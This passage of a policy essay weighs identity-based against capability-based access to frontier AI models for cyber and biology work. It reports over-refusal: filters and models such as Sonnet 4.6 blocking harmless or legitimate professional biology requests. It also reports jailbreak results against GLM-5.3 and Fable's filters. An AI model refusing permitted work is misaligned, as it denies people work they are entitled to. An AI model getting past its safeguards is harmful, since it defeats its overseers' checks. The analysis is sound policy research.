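The exemption frees 15,840 legitimate requests and lets through 95 more malicious ones, or about 167 legitimate requests for each malicious one. That tradeoff may be good if the requests are about reading malware and terrible if they are about building a pathogen. If the provider exempted 80% of all requests at random instead of checking identity, it would still block 3,960 legitimate requests, but it would let through 810 malicious ones rather than 145.

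A stricter filter on unverified users can't bring the number of malicious requests that get through back to 50, because verified users alone send 100. The provider would have to monitor verified accounts and stop 95 of those 100. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer, because a provider can make its checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But in this example, the number that get through nearly triples even though 90% of malicious requests come from unverified users.

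The table's last two rows show that the argument for using identity is strongest when the wording of a request reveals least about whether it is malicious. If requests are so ambiguous that a filter can only block a fifth of them at random, 800 malicious ones pass. Refusing everyone who lacks verification blocks just as many legitimate requests but lets only 100 malicious ones through. The accurate filter in the first row does better than this blanket refusal, letting through only 50.

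All of this depends on the assumption that only 10% of malicious requests come from verified accounts. Each additional percentage point lets through about ten more malicious requests. A provider would have trouble measuring this share because a successful impostor looks like any other customer.

### What vetted defenders have found

The largest body of evidence comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave examples from the company's own tests. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had patched both before the announcement.

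Partners soon reported their own results, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected several of them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

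In October, Anthropic said that at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities had been found through Glasswing between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 through October. The Hacker News reported that more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high severity. Anthropic based the count on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

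The count of 129,000 flaws found depends on what the partners told Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 CVEs, the entries in the main public catalog of software flaws, for the year to early November. Glasswing's partners would thus have found more flaws in four months than the whole world cataloged in ten. This is possible, because companies need not publish flaws they find in their own internal systems, but outsiders can't check the partners' count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the project's results, pointed out that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix their own software, those repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public records.

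Mozilla's result is easier to interpret because it consists of fixes. *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?*, an article on enterprise security, reported that Firefox 150 shipped with 271 fixes, compared with roughly 25 in a normal release. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* found only three CVEs credited to Anthropic in the matching Firefox advisory. Both counts may be right, since browser makers often group many memory errors under one CVE and many bugs don't merit an entry. The 271 fixes should therefore not be read as 271 separate ways to break into a browser.

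### How many flaws were fixed

Anthropic publishes more detail about the open-source projects it scans itself. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) gave these counts on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
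| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore released fixes for about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of these flaws directly to maintainers without the outside review, so not all of them are confirmed and some may be false alarms. The share with fixes was even lower around the start of the summer, when the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put it at 97 of 1,596, or about 6%.

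The dashboard's count of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to the report. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only the 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's disclosure ledger and called the result a staggering failure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the same number. As KIberblick concluded, 629 is the better measure of repairs, although many computers may not have installed them yet.

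The 94% confirmation rate also needs careful interpretation. The outside firms reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, so we can infer little about the rest from it. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Confirmed flaws are often less serious than the model rated them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

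Slow reporting wastes some of the work of finding flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In the following two months, according to VulnCheck, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it could trace to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first.

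Anthropic acknowledged on October 8, in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026), that the project's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Would a wider release have done as well?

None of these results come from comparing vetted users with a similar group that had open access. Anthropic ran the open-source scans itself, so the 629 patches are evidence of what a strong model and a large budget can do, but little evidence about whether vetting outside users works. The Glasswing partners also received up to $100 million in credits, which would have helped them find more flaws with almost any good model.

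Publicly recorded flaws rose sharply after Glasswing began. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organizations published around 1,550 in June, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement. The timing suggests that Glasswing contributed to the rise, but Epoch AI warned in its first analysis that a surge in spending could also explain it.

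Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified 112 issues in Firefox in two weeks in February, 22 of which received CVEs. It also noted that the security firm AISLE reported finding all 12 previously unknown flaws fixed in a January update of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. That update came months before anyone outside Anthropic had announced work with Mythos. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, but only one was confirmed, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools had.

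OpenAI's Codex Security, which scans code and proposes repairs, is more widely available than Glasswing. By April, OpenAI credited it with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes of critical and high-severity flaws, and it had provided free scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects. These results show that defenders can get many fixes from a tool without direct access to a restricted model. They can't be used to rank Codex Security above Glasswing, because OpenAI and Anthropic count different software in different ways.

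More finders might not have produced many more repairs, either. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. If thousands of strangers had scanned the same libraries, maintainers would probably have received more duplicates. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it, and maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The project covered only 15 software packages, but its record suggests that careful review can matter more than the number of people with access.

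The case for restricting Mythos rests more on its ability to write exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Exploits also help defenders, because a working one proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which would save reviewers time. A wider release would have given that help to many more defenders, including maintainers who could fix their own code, but it would also have let attackers use the model to write exploits. Epoch AI expected that defenders would then have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks, and maintainers were already struggling to keep up.

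## Why decide by what the model can do?

People who would reserve exploit writing for vetted defenders assume that some outsiders should have the ability and others should not. Supporters of capability-based access would apply the same rule to everyone, but they disagree about what it should be. Some would block or delay a dangerous ability for all users, because any user might misuse it. Others would release it to all users, because defenders will gain more from it than attackers. Both positions have several advantages over checking identities.

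When access depends on what the model can do, the same rule applies to everyone. Users don't have to scan a passport, and the provider creates no file linking a scientist's name to sensitive questions. A famous bank and an unknown bug hunter get the same access, so the provider can't favor its partners. An attacker gains no extra access by stealing an account, because no account has special rights.

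The provider can also test the rule before release. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's cyber filters, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of request. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress toward one in a brief session. A provider would find it much harder to test in advance how many impostors an identity check will admit.

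However, equal treatment can burden some users more than others. A filter on virology doesn't affect a history student, but it may remove most of the model's value for a virologist.

### How companies set thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a company adds protections to a model. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model rates High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, the month it launched Trusted Access for Cyber.

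OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) counts a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model, Astra. Its earlier models had reached only High, as Tarre noted in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). In one of OpenAI's later tests, Astra tried to exploit 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 had become public that summer, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.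 Buntz reported that Astra succeeded in running its own code about 39% of the time, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the highest rating in its framework, and two days later released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra. The rating had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, OpenAI can release even a Critical model to the public if it judges its safeguards sufficient.

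The safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The rule also varies by user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

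Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| What the model makes possible | Making or obtaining a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and using it | Developing and using a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
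| Anthropic's planned response | Filters, exemptions for trusted users, jailbreak testing, protection of the weights | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection |

A CB-2 model would do work that would otherwise require the team to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

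The uncertainty comes partly from how the company tests for CB-2. In one exercise, teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult research task. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but objected that nobody knew what score would have crossed it. This weakens the claim that a capability rule is easy to test, because the company can measure the model before release and may still have to judge whether the result crosses the threshold.

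### Fable's biology filter

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Before releasing Fable 5 in June, it was no longer certain that this was enough, because its models had become better at practical science and it worried that well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the way the outer shell assembles in a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

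Fable 5 therefore launched with a filter that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's policy calls for wider coverage at CB-2, but the company put a much wider filter on Fable 5 while still placing it below that level.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why a narrow filter is hard to build. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A filter that blocks questions about toxins and pathogens also blocks this work. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. It released the model with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

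Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block and described the harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related requests fell back to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, about 85% less often. Someone who wanted help with a lab result or a biology course was now much more likely to get an answer from Fable.

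The 85% reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how often the old filter caught harmless biology questions. If it caught 60 of every 100, the reduction would leave nine, but if it caught ten, one or two would remain. As Buntz noted, Anthropic didn't publish the original rate or the makeup of the test set.

Anthropic has also described the 85% in two ways. The August announcement applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gave the share of dangerous requests that the new filter misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the greater convenience came with less safety.

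The figure also leaves out most of the burden on professionals. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier blocks something it was supposed to allow. The classifier is supposed to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is working as intended when it sends a vaccine researcher to Opus 5. Even with no false positives, it would make Fable unusable for professional biology.

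The company reported a similar improvement for Fable 5.1's cyber filter, which intervenes about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows searches for flaws in source code. The safeguards still seem to affect ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, while Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic thinks handovers to weaker models probably lowered Fable's score.

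For professional biologists, Anthropic now bases access on who the user is instead of narrowing the filter further. By November, biomedical research organizations could apply for access to Mythos through an expanded verification program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How well models separate dangerous questions from harmless ones

Anthropic's figures describe one company's filter. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, compared 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three sets:

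- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading the checks on DNA orders.
- *Biomedical DURC* (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts on research that is useful but open to misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses.
- *Related Biology* has 144 prompts on harmless biology, including basic questions about alarming subjects.

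A model should refuse prompts in the first two sets when an ordinary user asks, and answer every prompt in the third. The researchers gave each model each prompt ten times. If a filter didn't block the reply, three smaller AI models voted on whether it contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A dangerous answer counted as an answer even if it included a warning.

The share of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share of all. Claude Opus 4.7 was similar, with 95.5% correct refusals and 78.7% of harmless prompts answered. The harmless questions these two models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, and they refused general biology questions much less often.

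A high refusal score has another drawback that the harmless prompts don't measure. Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to have access to the Biomedical DURC material, yet a model scores higher for refusing it. Sonnet 4.6 refused all but about 14 of the 398 prompts in the first two sets. Even if all 14 were in the DURC set, it refused about 90% of that set.

The researchers tested four of the models again on July 2, and three had changed considerably within weeks.

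| Model | Correct refusals, first run | Correct refusals, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

A test before release can therefore go out of date even if the model keeps its name. Encouragingly, Gemini's refusals rose by 28 points while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. Better protection doesn't have to mean many more false positives, at least for a model that starts with weak safeguards.

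The four strictest models also shared a weakness. More than 40% of the dangerous prompts that each one answered were about the same topic, which the researchers kept secret. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic.

BioTIER doesn't measure whether an answer would help anyone build a weapon, since an inaccurate answer counts the same as a correct one. It also uses single English prompts without jailbreaks, so a determined attacker might get more out of the strict models than these prompts did.

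### The case for releasing to everyone

Supporters of broad release argued their case most forcefully in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, a longtime security practitioner, objected to the withdrawal, to tighter guardrails, and to the practice of sending cyber questions to weaker models.

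Saxe claims that defenders were already losing. At the companies where he worked, testers hired to break in achieved their goals "to an alarming degree". If attackers can usually get in with the methods they have, a tool that finds more unknown flaws helps them little. Saxe argues that if a shortage of such flaws had been holding attackers back, AI would already have caused a visible surge in breaches, and he saw none.

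Defenders, by contrast, have too few engineers to repair years of accumulated weaknesses. Saxe hopes that each engineer will eventually work with a hundred AI agents that find and fix problems. Making such agents reliable will require new systems, and he expects the ideas for them to come from many places, including company security teams, open-source enthusiasts and graduate students. A provider that picks its users in advance would have to guess who will have the good ideas.

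He also appeals to history. In the 1990s, governments tried to restrict strong encryption. Later, people raised similar fears about Metasploit, a public toolkit for breaking into systems, and fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding programs random input. In his view, all three ended up openly available because they helped defenders more than attackers.

The lack of a surge in breaches is weaker evidence than Saxe suggests. Until June 9, only selected organizations could use Mythos-class models, and the public version had filters against offensive work. The lack of a surge is therefore evidence about earlier and restricted models, but offers little evidence of what would happen if anyone could use Mythos to write exploits. The historical examples are relevant, but Metasploit mainly packages attacks that people have already developed, while Astra found new flaws and exploited them in the same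 test. Saxe says he would support a lockdown if the evidence someday justified it.

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that openness favors defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. Mozilla's Firefox fixes support part of this argument, but Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview as a selected partner and has engineers to make the repairs. Krikorian says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and patch flaws, so greater numbers help only if the extra defenders can make repairs.

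Krikorian complained that the government had published no threshold that the models had crossed, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision. He does not oppose all capability rules, and a provider that announced its thresholds and test results in advance would meet part of his complaint even if it restricted the model.

### When most users are honest

The case against broad release is that some abilities are too harmful to release even if almost everyone would use them well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten million people each get $100 worth of help from an unrestricted biology model, for a total of $1 billion. Ten of them want to start an epidemic, and the model gives each a 1% chance of success that they would not otherwise have. The expected number of epidemics is then 0.1, so the release does more harm than good if an epidemic costs more than $10 billion,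 and COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars.

Halving the number of malicious users raises the break-even point only to $20 billion. Identity checks may not change the result much either. If the provider serves only 10,000 verified scientists who each gain $10,000, and one of them is malicious with the same 1% chance, the break-even point is again $10 billion. The best policy for an ability this dangerous may be to refuse everyone. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for the Catastrophe Avoidance set, except for researchers who check that the safeguards work.

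The same method gives a less clear answer for cybersecurity. More people want to steal data than start epidemics, but each theft does far less damage, and a company can patch its software afterward. If 10,000 thieves each have a 10% chance of success, about 1,000 thefts would succeed, and the $1 billion in benefits would cover losses of $1 million each. Reasonable changes to these numbers can reverse the conclusion. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could also cost far more than an ordinary theft.

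The biology argument depends on how much a model improves an attacker's chances, and the evidence on this is limited. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which novices did virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. Access to the models had no statistically significant overall benefit, although there were signs that it helped with some steps. Many participants in both groups failed to finish, which made an effect harder to detect. Today's models are much stronger, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they could help a novice, and it did not test trained teams.

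### Making access stricter as capability grows

A provider doesn't have to apply the same policy to every level of danger. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that access conditions become stricter as systems become more capable:

- *AI for Learning* covers systems of deliberately limited ability. Anyone can use them anonymously or download them.
- *AI for Exploration* covers more capable systems for research and business. Users increasingly have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring as the system's abilities grow.
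- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organizations get access, with full records of use, and nobody can download the weights.

Above all three lies a ceiling. If a system exceeds it, nobody should build or deploy it, whatever checks its users could pass.

Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. Each rating points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest one:

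T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a college wants to give students an AI agent for learning network defense. Its educational purpose suggests the first tier, and its technical skill suggests the second. But the agent works for long periods with authority to change outside systems, which may put its autonomy rating in the third. If so, the whole system belongs in the third tier despite its educational purpose, and the college has to qualify as a vetted organization.

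A second formula limits how widely the developer may offer the system. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous downloads by anyone. The rule is X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B never rises as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the stakes in the field (D) increase, and it never falls as evidence of safety (S) improves. B is zero at the capability ceiling.

These formulas show whether access should increase or decrease, but not by how much. Toh and Jain give no numbers for B, so two regulators could follow their model and still set very different limits. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators to assign the tiers, but acknowledge that the science of evaluation is still young.

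The model also assigns one tier to a whole system, even if only a small part of what the system can do is dangerous. If biology alone placed Fable in the highest tier, an accountant would have to belong to a vetted organization to use it for spreadsheets. Anthropic's filter is more precise in this respect because it restricts the biology without restricting the accountant's work.

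## How long does restricted access keep a capability from attackers?

A company can restrict only its own models. An attacker who fails Anthropic's identity check can wait until a rival builds a model with the same skill and sells it with weaker checks. If the rival publishes the weights, the attacker faces no check and can train away the model's refusals. Some attackers have quicker routes, such as stealing the weights or buying access through a middleman. Restricting access can therefore delay attackers but can't keep them out permanently. Whether the delay justifies the restriction depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders fix in the meantime.

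### How far open-weight models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general ability by finding, for each open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a combined index of tests. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

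For an attacker, the time between the two releases matters more. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so someone who wanted a downloadable model as good as Fable 5.1 had to wait 64 days. Raschka's figures also leave out closed models that only vetted users can use. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for two months before Fable 5 went on sale, so restricting access can give defenders a longer lead than these figures suggest.

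Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average lag of four months in May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two earlier open models four to seven months behind on cyber, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute and Epoch AI used different tests, so the two results don't show that the cyber lag has grown since.

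The estimated lag of open models can vary by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can also weaken one skill in an open model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before it published the weights. Kimi's 64-day figure is therefore weak evidence of how soon attackers could download a model that writes exploits as well as Anthropic's.

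GLM-5.3 is a better guide to that delay. In mid-August, Z.ai said it had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive license. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, attackers could download the model about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview appeared in early April.

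In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in warning about a competitor with looser safeguards, but Epoch AI's measurement is consistent with the claim that comparable models have arrived. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) counted the six to seven months back from October to a date between mid-March and late April.

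CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature when it argued in June that freely available models had already closed the gap.

### Whether defenders can patch in time

A 20-week delay protects people only if defenders use it to fix their software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security company Edgescan, in which the software sector took about 63 days on average to repair a known flaw. That is nine weeks, well within the delay, but a company that must first wait for someone else's patch needs the maintainer to publish it by about week 11. Many maintainers took far longer. By November, maintainers had fixed only about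 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

A patch can also help attackers before users install it. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they ship the update, and anyone can study the change to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a user.

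It is harder to tell what happened outside the laboratory once such models were available. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that some people called "Black October". Lambert's best guess was that defenders were putting more people and money into patching, and he read reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. We can't tell from the disclosures alone whether attackers or defenders gained more from the new tools.

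### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues used a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan while anticipating how the others will respond, to find out how long a head start should last. The leader is an AI laboratory, which chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over a few software flaws, each taking one action a week.

The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

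Each action has a weekly chance of success that depends on which model the player has. With Claude Opus 4.6, an attacker who knows of a flaw has a 14% chance per week of producing an exploit. Mythos Preview raises this to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises only from 24% to 31%. A step with a weekly chance p takes 1/p weeks on average, so these estimates give the following times for a single flaw:

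| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the new model, both work faster, but the attacker speeds up more and finishes three weeks ahead. When only the defender has it, the defender ships the patch first. When the laboratory gives it to nobody, the attacker still finishes first, but by less than three weeks.

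Each attack costs the defender one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of users who haven't installed the patch, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The laboratory cares about the defender's result, but it also pays for holding the model back:

U = u − 0.05 × W

Here U is the laboratory's payoff, u is the defender's welfare, and W is the number of weeks the attacker has to wait. The defender's welfare is negative because attacks cause losses. The researchers solved the race by working backward from week 48, then compared every possible W.

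In the case with two flaws, the best choice for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with an immediate public release, this reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raised the defender's welfare by 3.48. The laboratory lost 1.2 from the delay, but its payoff still rose by about 2.3 overall.

Upgrading both players together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview had a much smaller effect. Welfare rose only from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became more frequent. This counts against Saxe's hope that defenders gain most from a wide release. But the game has one attacker and one defender, so it can't test Krikorian's argument that defenders win because they outnumber attackers.

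### How far to trust the 168 days

Nobody has measured the weekly chances of success. The researchers had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated the chances from benchmark results and the models' documentation. To see how much errors would matter, they redrew the estimates at random 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next. Early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the step, with 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. However, all five experts were the same model, so they may share mistakes that their disagreements don't reveal. The redraws also kept the rules of the game fixed.

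How long the window should last is much less certain than whether to have one. When the researchers modeled one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. Real software has thousands of flaws, but they limited the game to three because larger versions became too hard to compute. No public data exist on the laboratory's cost of delay, so they chose it from a range in which the best window was neither zero nor the longest possible. They describe their result as a strategy that helps defenders rather than a precise duration.

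The game probably also makes patching too fast, because it uses Edgescan's 63-day average as the time by which every user has installed the patch. If users install it at a steady rate until day 63, the average is only about 32 days. A steady rollout with a 63-day average would last about 18 weeks.

The game's assumptions about the defender matter most for an access program. The game has a single defender, who always gets the new model, can work on every flaw and can see how far the attacker has got. A real program admits some defenders and leaves others with the old model. If everyone who maintains a piece of software is outside the program, the window gives them no head start, because they have the same old model as the attackers.

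By a rough calculation, a 24-week window does more good than harm only if admitted defenders look after more than about 34% of the software at risk. This assumes that everyone else fares about as well as they would under a public release. If the defenders' share is s, the gain is 3.48 × s, and the loss from delay is still 1.2. A laboratory with lower coverage could choose a shorter window or admit more defenders.

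The game also leaves out rival laboratories. Its attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory gives them access to the new model. In reality, GLM-5.3 probably arrived around week 20, before the 24 weeks were over. Landolt and colleagues leave competing laboratories and unequal defenders to future work.

### Who Does Withholding Delay?

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a restriction delays only people who can't get a similar ability elsewhere. A state agency might steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small hospital's security team may have no alternative. The restriction could then delay the hospital longer than the agency.

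Commey gives each group a rate λ (lambda) at which it finds an adequate substitute. A rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months. Lifting the restriction gives a group something new only if it still has no substitute, and the chance of that after t years is e^(−λt). Sophisticated attackers have the ability for longer than defenders if and only if their rate is higher (λ_S > λ_D).

That inequality alone doesn't settle whether to restrict, because the groups would do different things with the model. Commey also counts opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and will mostly use whatever is easy to get. In slightly simplified notation, restriction is the better policy when

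h_S·e^(−λ_S·t) + h_O·e^(−λ_O·t) + I > b·e^(−λ_D·t)

Here h_S and h_O are the harm that sophisticated and opportunistic attackers would do with the model, and b is the harm defenders would prevent with it. I is any lasting loss from a release that nobody can undo. The left side is what the restriction prevents, and the right side is the protection lost because of it.

A verified-access program gives up less protection because some defenders already have the model. If those defenders provide a share a of the possible protection, the right side becomes (1 − a)·b·e^(−λ_D·t).

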